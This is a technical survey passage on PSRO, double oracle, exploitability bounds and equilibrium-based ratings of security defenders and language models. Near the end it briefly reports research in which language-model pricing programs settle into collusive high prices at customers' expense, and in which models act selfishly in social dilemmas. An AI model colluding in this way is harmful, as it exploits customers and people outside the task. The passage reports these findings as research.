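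A neural-network attacker can show that a defender has a weakness without showing what it is. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the oracle and has it write each policy as a Python program with comments. In each round of the PSRO loop, the prompt gives the model the rules of the game and either the source code of the main opponents in the current equilibrium or a summary of how they play.

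The Google DeepMind researchers tested three versions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The zero-shot version accepts the model's first program. Linear refinement runs the program against the current mixture and, if the program loses on average, has the model revise it up to ten times. The third version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many programs, has a language model modify them and favours those with the highest scores.

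One test game was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 rounds, with 43 programs from past tournaments as opponents. Playing at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so it can't exploit a predictable one. The other game was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: a near-perfect equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. The baseline was PSRO with neural-network policies. The table shows each method's average result and its average loss to the opponent that did best against it.

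| Method | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Worst loss | Leduc, average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, zero-shot | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Code, linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural-network PSRO | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

All the code-writing versions beat the neural-network baseline by a wide margin, but the baseline was weak. In rock-paper-scissors it did much worse than a random player, which would average zero. A different self-trained baseline from earlier research averaged 164.8 with a worst loss of 16.3, better than every code-writing version in the table on both measures. The worst losses were measured only against the listed opponents, so these programs could lose by more to a new opponent trained to exploit them.

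The model needed the opponents' code or descriptions to write programs that were hard to exploit. When Hennes and colleagues removed this information from the zero-shot prompt, the average result in rock-paper-scissors was still 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2. The model could evidently write good general-purpose players from what it already knew, and they acknowledge that its training data probably included strategies for the game.

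The programs are also readable. The best rock-paper-scissors player combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gives much more weight to those that have recently been right. The best Leduc player estimates how often its opponent folds and uses that to calculate whether raising is worthwhile. Against the opponent that always folds, it learns to bluff constantly. An evaluator could read an attack program in the same way to find out which weakness it exploits. It is still unknown whether the approach works in games with much larger observations, such as StarCraft.

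In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both sides of a contest between policies for completing a task and environments that make the task harder. The payoff is the policy's success rate. The tasks were solving mazes with locked doors, steering around obstacles and driving in CARLA, a detailed traffic simulator. GPT-5.2 wrote the code for the main experiments.

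*COvolve* applies the equilibrium to only one side's training. Each new environment is the candidate that most reduces the success of the current Nash mixture of policies, but each new policy is written for the latest environment alone. Policies can therefore forget how to handle earlier environments, and the Nash mixture compensates by keeping older policies in use. The researchers compared this mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies. These are the success rates in environments that none of the policies had seen:

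| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal weights | Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| New town in CARLA | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The Nash mixture did no better than the latest policy in the mazes, which were easier than the ones the system had generated. It did better in the driving test, but each figure comes from only two evolutionary runs, and the latest policy's results had a standard deviation of 0.09, as large as the difference between the two. The mixture's advantage was clearer on the environments generated during training, where the latest policy often failed at earlier tasks.

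The environment writer could have won every contest by building a maze with no exit. Sygkounas and colleagues prevented this with hand-written checks that reject impossible environments. An attacker written by a language model for a security simulator needs similar limits, or it may win by doing something no real attacker could do.

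## What policy-space response oracles guarantee, and at what cost

After several rounds of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an evaluator has a table of trained attackers and defenders and an equilibrium between them. An attacker outside the table might still do better against the defender's mixture. Double oracle, the exact version of the method, can rule this out, but PSRO can't because it finds best responses through training and estimates payoffs from a limited number of runs.

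### Why double oracle stops at an equilibrium

Suppose each side has finitely many strategies, all payoffs are exact and each oracle returns a true best response. Let (*x*, *y*) be the equilibrium of the current restricted game, and let *r* be the first player's best response to *y* among all its strategies in the full game. If *r* is already in the restricted game, then for every strategy *s*,

u(*s*, *y*) ≤ u(*r*, *y*) ≤ u(*x*, *y*).

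The first step holds because *r* is a best response in the full game, and the second because *x* is a best response in the restricted game. The first player therefore can't gain by switching to any other strategy. If the second player's best response is also already in the restricted game, (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium of the full game.

Each round that does not end the algorithm adds at least one new strategy to the table. The algorithm never removes a strategy, so it eventually runs out of new ones. *CAP-DO* (2026) bounds the number of additions by the number of strategies missing at the start. If the defender and attacker each have 1,000 possible strategies and the table starts with one for each, the algorithm can add at most 1,998.

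### What a trained attacker can prove

PSRO's oracle is a learning algorithm, so its response may earn less than the best one. Let δ be the largest such shortfall on either side (in the earlier sample-size formulas, δ was a failure probability). Let τ again be the largest payoff error, now including the payoffs of the new response. If the trained response *r* appears to gain *g* = û(*r*, *y*) − û(*x*, *y*), then for every strategy *s*,

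u(*s*, *y*) − u(*x*, *y*) ≤ u(*r*, *y*) + δ − u(*x*, *y*) ≤ *g* + 2τ + δ.

The first step uses the definition of δ, and the second uses two payoff estimates that are each off by at most τ. If *g* is the larger of the two players' measured gains, exploitability is at most *g* + 2τ + δ. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proved the version without sampling error. Exploitability is also at least *g* − 2τ, because a player can switch to the trained response.

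In the original breach table, the company runs D1 40% of the time and holds A1 and A2 to a breach rate of 40%. A search finds the less reliable version of A3, which breaches the mixture in 56% of simulated contests, so *g* is 0.16. If τ is 0.02, the attacker can gain at least 0.12 by switching. The version of A3 that always recognises the defender would succeed 64% of the time. If no attacker does better, δ is 0.08 and the upper limit is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.28. The true regret, 0.24, lies between the two limits. But an evaluator who has never seen the better version doesn't know δ and can report only the lower limit.

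Suppose the search fails and returns a copy of A2. The measured gain is zero, as it would be if no attacker could beat the mixture, but the true regret is still 0.24. The evaluator can't know δ without knowing how well the best possible attacker does, which is what they ran the search to find out. They can therefore conclude very little from a trained attacker that fails, although one that succeeds does prove a weakness.

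*Policy Space Response Oracles* uses the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a profile that a limited search has failed to improve on. According to the survey, PSRO eventually reaches a true equilibrium of a finite game if its oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. This guarantee does not limit how long that takes.

Occasionally, the limits of the payoff scale can show that a solution is a true equilibrium. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) computes the attacker's best response exactly but trains the other side's policies with reinforcement learning. It calls its solutions "empirical" equilibria because it has no bound on δ for the trained side. A solution with zero captures is the exception, because the trained side can't do better than zero. If the payoff estimates are accurate, that solution is a true equilibrium.

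The usual rules for ending training don't limit δ. In the neural-network experiments in *XDO*, training could end once another 20,000 episodes raised a response's average reward by less than 0.01. Such a rule could end training before the response learns an attack that requires a rare sequence of moves.

A larger search at the end is more informative. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, trained three responses per player from different random starts and kept the best. They trained each response for 100,000 episodes, twice the budget they used during PSRO. The result is still a lower limit, but probably a tighter one.

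### Games that take exponentially many rounds

Even with exact oracles, double oracle may take too long to finish. A defender that chooses one of three actions for each of 20 types of alert has 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, say that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in enormous games, but prove that some small games take exponentially many rounds.

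In their main example, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. The higher number wins one point from the lower, or two points if it is exactly one higher. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the top number. Suppose both start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins two points, while any larger number would win only one. With 0 and 1 in the table, both players choose 1, and the best response is 2. The table grows by one number per round. Until the top number enters, each player could gain two points by switching, so exploitability stays constant and doesn't show progress.

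The players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, which takes only a few game states per digit. Twenty digits give about a million numbers and therefore about a million rounds. Random starting numbers help little, because on average a third of the numbers lie above both starting numbers, which leaves about 350,000 rounds. The process might finish sooner with a less exact oracle if it sometimes returned a number far above the best response.

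Large equilibria don't always cause this trouble. Zhang and Sandholm also analyse a guessing game, which could represent a company hiding a file at one of a million addresses from an attacker who gets one guess. The exact equilibrium uses every address, so double oracle has to add them all to reach it. But after 200 rounds, each side has about 100 addresses in the table and the attacker finds the file 1% of the time. The company could gain at most one percentage point by using a new address.

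For tree-form games, their exponential results depend on unlucky choices between equally good options. In the zero-sum case, the algorithm keeps adding responses that are tied for best but don't help later. This slow case disappears if the algorithm adds a response only when it improves that player's payoff. They left open whether a tree-form game can take exponentially long without such unlucky choices.

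*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a method that tries several training targets in each round and keeps a promising one. With exact oracles and enough candidates, the expected number of rounds in some games is at most about 2 + 2*S*, where *S* is the number of strategies in the equilibrium's support. But trying more candidates means computing more best responses in each round.

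### Mixing actions instead of whole policies

PSRO can also need many policies because it treats each one as indivisible. *XDO* illustrates this with a game in which player 1 chooses one of two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and both players see the choice before they make their moves. A policy for player 2 specifies a move for each round, so player 2 has nine policies. PSRO with exact best responses had to add all nine in 122 of 150 trials.

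Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) adds actions to the game tree. Suppose the table has one defender that isolates a machine after either of two alarms and another that ignores both. PSRO can randomise between them only at the start of a contest. XDO can combine them into a defender that isolates the machine after one alarm and ignores the other, without training a new policy.

The restricted tree also limits the number of rounds to at most the total number of information states for both players. An information state is everything a player has observed and done so far. In every round before the last, some best response must use an action that the restricted tree lacks, and adding it opens up at least one new information state. In Leduc poker, again with exact best responses, XDO reached a summed exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds that PSRO needed. PSRO was still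 more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after seven.

However, each XDO round can require much more computation. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that halves the permitted error in the restricted game's solution every round. Halving the error takes about four times as many solving steps, so the number of steps grows about a trillionfold after 20 rounds. The original Leduc experiments reduced the permitted error by only 2% per round, which adds about 4% to the number of steps each time. This growth is still exponential, but it matters much less over a few dozen rounds.

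Tang and colleagues' alternative, Periodic Double Oracle, computes new best responses after a fixed number of solving steps. Its worst-case computation grows only polynomially with the number of information states. With a period of 50 steps, it performed much better than XDO in Leduc poker.

Few security simulators come with a usable game tree. McAleer and colleagues therefore also built a neural version of XDO, which lets a player choose at each decision which of its collected policies to follow. It beat PSRO in a version of Leduc poker with 20 copies of every action, but by a smaller margin than XDO had in the exact experiments. Solving the restricted game took a large share of the training, and the guarantee no longer applied because both the solver and the oracle were learning algorithms.

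### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

Most evaluations stop long before PSRO converges, and the last table they produce isn't necessarily the best. The earlier example of rising regret depended on a weak oracle, but regret can also rise with exact best responses. The table below has the same pattern as an example in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022), with payoffs converted to breach rates. K, L and M are defenders, and R, S and T are attackers.

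| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **L** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **M** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The company starts with K and the attacker with R, which gives a breach rate of 50%. The attacker's best response to K is S, which raises the rate to 70%, and the company's best response to R is L, which lowers it to 30%. Exploitability is 0.2. Once L and S are added to the table, L does better than K against both attackers and S does better than R against both defenders, so the new equilibrium is L against S. But T breaches L 90% of the time and M limits S to 10%, so exploitability doubles to 0.4. An evaluator who stopped here would recommend L, whose worst-case breach rate is 20 percentage points higher than K's.

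Double oracle can increase exploitability round after round. In a nine-strategy game, it did so in every round except the last, and according to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), exploitability can rise without limit before convergence.

Anytime double oracle prevents this in two-player zero-sum games by solving a separate game for each side. In the company's game, the company may use only its collected defenders, but the attacker may use every strategy in the true game. With K and L available, the company runs K two-thirds of the time and L the rest. S and T then each succeed 63.3% of the time, which is below the worst case for either defender alone. In the attacker's game, the restriction is reversed, and the attacker plays R two-thirds of the time and S the rest. Exploitability falls to 0.13.

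As in the previous section, every earlier mixture stays available as the table grows, so the company's lowest worst-case breach rate can't rise, and the breach rate that the attacker can guarantee can't fall. The gap between these two rates is the sum of the players' regrets, so that sum can't rise either. The algorithm also finishes in at most as many rounds as there are strategies, but when several best responses are tied, it has to choose one that isn't already in the table. Otherwise it can get stuck while exploitability is still high.

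In a real evaluation, nobody can list every attacker. Anytime PSRO instead trains one attacker continuously against the company's mixture and regularly shifts the mixture towards defenders that do well against that attacker. It does the same with the roles reversed. This reintroduces δ, because a defender's worst case looks better than it is if the attacker hasn't yet learned to exploit that defender.

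Even so, Anytime PSRO usually avoided large increases in exploitability. In a continuous game that is hard for PSRO, PSRO's exploitability rose many times and took about five million episodes to return to the level of a random start. Anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely rose and stayed below PSRO's throughout. In Leduc poker with neural-network responses, the two finished at similar levels, but Anytime PSRO's exploitability fluctuated much less.

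An evaluator can get some of this benefit without the new training target by running ordinary PSRO and searching for the least exploitable mixture only once, before reporting a result.

### General-sum games

The termination proof and the *g* + 2τ + δ bound still hold in general-sum games, because they depend only on how much each player could gain by switching strategies. The argument for Anytime PSRO fails in these games, because the best attack for the attacker may not be the worst one for the defender. To get a worst-case figure, the evaluator can run Anytime PSRO on the defender's payoffs alone, as if the attacker only wanted to harm the defender.

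General-sum tables are also harder to solve, and when there are several equilibria, the solver's choice affects which strategies PSRO trains next. Zhang and Sandholm give a bad case in another number game. A player who picks exactly one more than the opponent gains a little, and the opponent loses more than that. If the numbers are equal, both players get zero, and with any other combination both lose. If the solver always picks the equilibrium with the highest number so far, each round adds only the next number. After exponentially many rounds, both players still get zero, as they did at the start.

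Some variants use a solution concept other than Nash equilibrium. According to *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Joint PSRO converges to a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. This equilibrium is hard to interpret in a security contest because an attacker and a defender have no common mediator. Another variant uses α-Rank, which scores strategies by how common they become in a long evolutionary process. This variant converges to a set of strategy profiles that the process never leaves, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

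### Removing the payoff runs

*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) speeds up solving the table, but this is usually the quickest step of a PSRO round. A faster solver also can't make up for an oracle that misses an attack.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulating the missing policy pairs took most of the time in their tests. When each side reaches 100 policies, the two newest ones create 199 new pairs, which take 199,000 runs at 1,000 runs per pair. Liu and colleagues estimate that training one response usually takes around 10,000. With four players and ten policies each, one round needs 3.4 million runs. Simulation would take a smaller share of the time for an attacker that needs millions of episodes to train.

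The payoff-budget methods in an earlier section simulate fewer pairs of policies, whereas Simulation-Free PSRO needs no separate payoff simulations during training. In Anytime PSRO, a new policy plays against the collected opponents while it trains, and those results are enough to adjust the opponents' probabilities. Liu and colleagues also limit the number of policies, because having many opponents leaves few training episodes for each. A limit of 30 worked well in their games.

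When the list is full, the method has to drop a policy. It builds a rough payoff table from the training episodes and solves it for an equilibrium. The policies in the equilibrium's support form a group, and the method repeats this with the remaining policies until every policy belongs to a group. It then drops the policy with the least weight in the last group. This protects a specialist that loses to most opponents but beats an important one, which a ranking by average payoff would discard. The procedure assumes that both players choose from the same strategies, so an evaluator would have to adapt it for attackers and defenders.

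PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel (a bidding card game) and 6.23 times as long in the three-player version. The new method also had lower exploitability in both two-player games, though only slightly lower than its closest competitor in Leduc. Exploitability took too long to compute in the three-player game, so the researchers compared skill ratings instead, and the new method had the highest. But they used different components in different games, and a new simulator might need its own tuning.

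For an evaluator, the main drawback is that the payoff table is only rough. It averages results from when the new policy was still learning, which makes the final mixture difficult to choose, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Dropping policies also invalidates the termination proof, because a discarded attacker might have to be found again. An evaluator could use the method to find strong attackers and then simulate the final pairs properly, though this would use up some of the time saved.

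### Training both sides on the same episodes

PSRO normally runs one set of episodes to train the attacker and another to train the defender. Bighashdel and colleagues proposed Joint Experience Best Response, which has the two current mixtures play each other and trains both new policies on the recorded episodes. With two players, this halves the number of training episodes.

But the recordings show only what the current policies do. If no attacker in the mixture probes the network first, a new attacker can't learn from the recordings that probing would reveal the defender. The simple version of the method stayed close to PSRO in Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which the recordings covered every situation, but in Leduc poker it stalled at a higher exploitability.

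The most successful fix let the policies in training make some of the moves during data collection. With these policies in control half the time, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc after 100 rounds, using one million training episodes instead of two million. Using ordinary training in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap and raised the total to about 1.1 million episodes. Random moves helped less, and when they made up more than 40% of play, the results were worse than with no exploration.

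Results were similar in three continuous control games, where the version with targeted exploration roughly matched PSRO. All results are averages over only three random seeds, and in the control games the researchers had to estimate exploitability with trained responses.

They also proved a bound on the error that exploration adds. If *R* is the payoff range and *e* is the share of exploratory moves, exploitability is at most δ + 2*Re*. The setting that worked best has an *e* of 0.5, so the second term equals the entire payoff range and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also treats *e* as the chance that a whole policy changes, although the method explores at every decision. With ten decisions and an *e* of 0.1, a player makes at least one exploratory move in 65% of contests. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The method's savings also don't extend to the runs that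 fill the payoff table.

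## Turning the solved game into a verdict on each system

A payoff table and its equilibrium describe a whole contest, but someone choosing a defender usually wants a score for each one. Different ways of calculating that score give conflicting results even on the breach table from the first section, where A1 breaches D1 10% of the time and D2 60%, while A2 breaches D1 70% of the time and D2 20%.

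### Four scores for one table

The mean breach rate is 40% for both defenders, but only because the pool has one copy of each attacker. Repeated training can add many near-copies of the same attacker. If the pool had nine copies of A1 and one of A2, D1's mean would fall to 16% and D2's would rise to 56%, even though neither defender had changed and no attacker could do anything new.

Adding copies doesn't affect the worst case, which is 70% for D1 and 60% for D2. The worst case is the right comparison for a company that will install one program and expects attackers to find out which. It leaves out the benefit of randomising, which in this table holds both attackers to 40%.

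A third method scores each strategy by its average payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mixture. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues called it Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). The equilibrium attacker uses A1 and A2 half the time each, so both defenders score 40%. If the table has nine copies of A1, they still share half the probability and the scores stay the same, a property called clone invariance. When a zero-sum table has several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, which gives each copy an equal share.

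The fourth score comes from evolutionary biology. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, imagine one population of defenders and one of attackers. Everyone in a population uses the same program until a rare mutant tries another, which then either takes over or dies out. If the new program earns *g* more than the old one against the other population, it takes over with probability

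(1 − e^(−α*g*)) / (1 − e^(−α*mg*)),

where *m* is the population size and α is the strength of selection. If *g* is zero, the probability is 1/*m*. A program's score is the share of time its population spends using it in the long run.

With the large α recommended for α-Rank, better programs nearly always take over a population and worse ones almost never do. In the breach table, the populations then follow the best-response cycle from the first section and spend a quarter of their time on each pair of programs, so D1 and D2 tie at 50%. With α = 1 and 50 members per population, D2 leads 54% to 46%. But α-Rank is not clone-invariant. When nine of the ten attackers are copies of A1, a mutant that can beat D2 appears nine times as often, and D1's share rises to 64%.

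| Score | D1 | D2 | D1, nine copies of A1 | D2, nine copies of A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean breach rate | 40% | 40% | 16% | 56% |
| Worst breach rate | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Breach rate against the equilibrium attacker | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| α-Rank share (higher is better) | 50% | 50% | 64% | 36% |

Elo ratings, which many leaderboards borrowed from chess, have the same weakness as the mean. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that an Elo rating is essentially an average of the log odds of winning. Elo also can't represent cycles. For three Go programs that beat one another in a circle, Elo ratings predicted a 59% chance that one version of AlphaGo would beat another, but it had won only 30% of the time.

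Clone invariance isn't always desirable. If 90% of the attacks on a company really are A1, and the attackers don't adapt, 16% is the correct forecast for D1 and the company should install it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises this objection to Nash averaging, which has no way to give important tasks more weight. It also points out that Nash averaging may rate agents using only a few tasks, even when the evaluator has data on many more.

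### Why the leading defenders tie

D1 and D2 tie under Nash averaging because if one did better against the equilibrium attacker, the company would use only that one. All strategies in a player's support therefore have the same expected payoff, so equilibrium scores can distinguish them only from strategies outside the support.

Balduzzi and colleagues re-scored 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The human baseline, which had trailed several programs on average score, tied for first place with every other agent that had positive weight. They concluded that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs, and that AI agents had not yet surpassed humans on it.

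Defenders that tie for first place may not be equally good, because their scores tie exactly even when the estimated payoffs are wrong. When the unlucky evaluator in an earlier section estimated D1's breach rate against A2 as 50% instead of 70%, both defenders scored 35% against the estimated equilibrium attacker. With the true payoffs, that attacker breaches D1 47.5% of the time and D2 35% of the time. New runs against the same attacker mixture would reveal the difference.

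The equilibrium weights are a poor tiebreaker between D1 and D2 because they don't measure quality. The company runs D2 60% of the time and D1 40% because those weights make A1 and A2 equally attractive to the attacker. The weights also depend on how many times the table lists each system. If it lists D2 twice and the weight is split evenly, each copy gets 30% and D1 ranks first.

A more useful measure of each defender is what the company would lose without it. Without D1, the equilibrium breach rate rises from 40% to 60%, and without D2 it rises to 70%, so D2 contributes more. An evaluator has to remove all copies of a defender together, because removing one of two identical programs has no effect.

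Equilibrium scores can undervalue a defender that does reasonably well against every attacker. Suppose a new defender, D5, lets both attackers through 50% of the time. It scores 50% against the equilibrium attacker, the worst of the three defenders. But its worst case is also 50%, which is better than the other two defenders' worst cases, so a company that can run only one program should choose D5. The equilibrium score is the right guide only for a company that can randomise between defenders.

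Small changes in payoffs can make the scores jump. Balduzzi and colleagues give a three-agent example in which all the scores are zero until one payoff difference crosses a threshold, and then one agent's score drops to −1.5. An evaluator should recalculate the ranking on resampled data, as in the bootstrap, before reporting that one system is better than another.

### When attackers can study the defender first

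Attackers can often buy a security product or probe it for weeks. A Stackelberg, or leader-follower, solution fits that situation better than a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that neither side sees the other's strategy before choosing its own. In a Stackelberg solution, the defender commits to a mixture of strategies, anticipating that the attacker will learn the probabilities and respond to them.

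As the first section explained, the two solutions give the defender the same value in a zero-sum game, but they can differ in a general-sum game. Suppose the breach rates stay the same, but each breach by A1 costs the company $100,000 and each breach by A2 costs $900,000, while the attacker values all breaches equally.

In the Nash equilibrium, the company still runs D1 40% of the time, because that makes the two attacks equally successful. The attacker uses A1 90% of the time, which makes the two defenders equally costly. The company's average loss is $72,000 per contest.

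Now suppose the company publicly commits to running D1 39% of the time. A1 succeeds in 40.5% of contests and A2 in 39.5%, so the attacker always uses A1, and the average loss falls to $40,500. The company can bring the loss as close as it likes to $40,000 by committing to run D1 closer to 40% of the time. Without the commitment, if the attacker always used A1, the company would want to run D1 all the time, and the attacker would then switch to A2.

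| Company's policy | Attacker's response | Average loss | Loss if the attacker uses A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash mixture, 40% D1 | 90% A1, 10% A2 | $72,000 | $360,000 |
| Commit to 39% D1 | A1 | $40,500 | $355,500 |
| Always D2 | A1 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Always D1 | A2 | $630,000 | $630,000 |

D1 and D2 each cost $72,000 against the Nash attacker, so a Nash score would tie them. If attackers can observe the company's choice, D1 costs $630,000 and D2 costs $60,000.

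The 39% policy has the lowest average loss but relies on the attacker noticing a difference of one percentage point and caring about nothing else. An attacker who slightly prefers A2 for some other reason would cost the company $355,500. Always running D2 is safer because A1 then succeeds three times as often as A2, which gives the attacker a strong reason to choose A1.

### More than one equilibrium

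All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, but a general-sum game can have several equilibria that lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a company can isolate a machine at the first alarm or quietly watch it, and an attacker can steal data quickly or slowly. Each cell shows the company's loss and then the attacker's gain, in thousands of dollars.

| | Quick theft | Slow theft |
|---|---|---|
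| **Isolate** | 50, 30 | 40, 10 |
| **Watch** | 90, 40 | 20, 50 |

Isolating and stealing quickly are best responses to each other, so they form one equilibrium. Watching and stealing slowly form a second. In a third, the company isolates with probability one-third and the attacker steals quickly with probability one-third. Isolating looks $40,000 better than watching in the first equilibrium, $20,000 worse in the second and equally good in the third. An analyst whose solver returns only one equilibrium would not see that the comparison depends on which one it returns.

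One option is to average the company's loss over the equilibria. This gives about $37,800, which is not its loss in any of them, and the figure would change if the solver missed one. Another is to use risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when neither side knows which one the other will play. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy, isolating costs the company $45,000 on average and watching costs $55,000, while quick theft earns the attacker $35,000 and slow theft $30,000. Risk dominance therefore selects isolation and quick theft.

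That calculation also depends on how many times each attack is listed in the table. If slow theft were listed three times, weighting every listed attack equally would make slow theft 75% likely, and watching would appear to have a lower expected loss than isolating.

A report on a general-sum game should list the equilibria the solver found, give the verdict under each, and name any rule used to choose among them. It should also give each defender's worst-case loss, which doesn't depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Here the worst case is $50,000 for isolating and $90,000 for watching.

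Finding an equilibrium in a large general-sum game can be slow. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class with no known fast general algorithm. Unless such an algorithm exists, no method can approximate an equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with both the size of the payoff table and the accuracy required.

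### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Two groups at Google DeepMind have extended clone-invariant scores beyond two-player zero-sum games and applied them to language models. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates strategies without first choosing an equilibrium. A hypothetical mediator draws a complete strategy profile, and each strategy's rating is what a player would gain by always using it instead of following the mediator. The algorithm chooses the mediator's probabilities to make the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain, and repeats with the remaining strategies. The ratings are unique and never positive.

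In a two-player zero-sum game, these scores equal the Nash averages minus the value of the game. D1 and D2 would both get 0, and D5 would get −0.1. In the theft example, isolating and watching tie because the mediator sends the two sides to the first equilibrium a third of the time and to the second two-thirds of the time. Without a real mediator, the tie is little help in choosing between isolating and watching.

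Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. In their game, two players each pick a model and a third picks the task. Each model player receives its model's score minus the rival's, and the task player receives the size of the gap, so it gains most from tasks that separate the models. On data from August 2024, Elo and the plain average gave nearly identical ratings, while deviation ratings produced a four-way tie for first between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini.

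Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a similar game to compare 17 models on 500 prompts. At first, the equilibrium and Elo rankings differed by only one or two places for a few models. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500.

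To choose among equilibria, Liu and colleagues start with players mixing evenly over their strategies and gradually make them more sensitive to payoffs. Copies of a strategy can skew the standard version of this method, for the same reason as in the theft example, so they use a version that gives a group of identical strategies the weight of one. Among the 128 Nash equilibria they examined, it picked the risk-dominant one. The new version is guaranteed to correct only for exact copies, though the rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were merely similar.

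Their version with a mediator tied Gemini 1.5 Pro with two GPT-4 models, while their Nash version separated all three. Whether there was a single winner therefore depended on the solution concept. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own.

### When the strategy is a choice of model

Several 2026 studies treat the choice of language model as the strategy. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) paired ten open-weight models in five classic games, with 300 runs per pairing. In Chicken, where two players each decide whether to back down, Granite 4.1 3B had the highest average score, 87.5 out of 100, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.9. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, Llama scored highest with 48.9, and Granite scored 26.0. Play also differed within the Granite family. The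 8B version did not back down in 96% of its Chicken games, while the 3B and 30B versions always did.

The researchers needed about 150 runs per pairing before the number of detectable differences between models levelled off, compared with around five repetitions for typical question-answering benchmarks. Each model's score is an average over the pool, which includes three Granite models, so a different pool could change the rankings.

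They also tested programs that choose a model each round. A simple method that learned only from past results did better than more elaborate ones that analysed the text of the game, but it did not beat always using the best single model. These results come from one 300-round run against each opponent.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored six models in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. It reported average payoffs, deviation ratings, and payoffs after a simulated population had shifted towards the more successful models. The Gemini 3 models did best overall. All the models acted selfishly in the basic games, but when the researchers added mechanisms such as binding contracts or repeated play, the population shift increased cooperation. A model's payoff can therefore depend on whether the evaluator averages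 over today's models or over the mix that competition would produce.

A strategy that does well in equilibrium can harm people outside the game. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studied pricing programs, including some based on language models. Each strategy combined a pretrained policy with a rule for adapting it during play. When the two sellers had equal costs, every type of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium in which the sellers kept prices high at customers' expense. A regulator would need to measure harm to customers separately, because neither seller's payoff includes it.

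Even a model that nobody uses can affect the result. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used data from 80,100 bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games between 13 language models. In their analysis, two players each choose a model, and a regulator chooses the market rules that give the fairest or most efficient equilibrium. Where there were several equilibria, the researchers averaged the outcomes across them.

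In one example, the players, Alice and Bob, earn 0.49 and 0.50 under perfectly fair rules. Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and fairness would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator switches to rules with a fairness of 0.990. Nobody uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

With fixed rules, removing an unused strategy doesn't change the equilibrium. The unused model matters here because the regulator compares different sets of rules, and Alice would use the model under some of them. Across more than 50,000 simulated releases, the new model often helped one player and hurt the other. In some settings, up to about three in ten of those cases were ones where the regulator changed the rules and neither player used the new model.

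Letting the regulator ban one model made the pattern more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that maximised fairness, its share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, because each release could now change both the rules and the choice of which model to ban. An evaluator comparing possible rules should therefore keep models with zero equilibrium weight in the table until the rules are settled.

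## Results in simulated network defence

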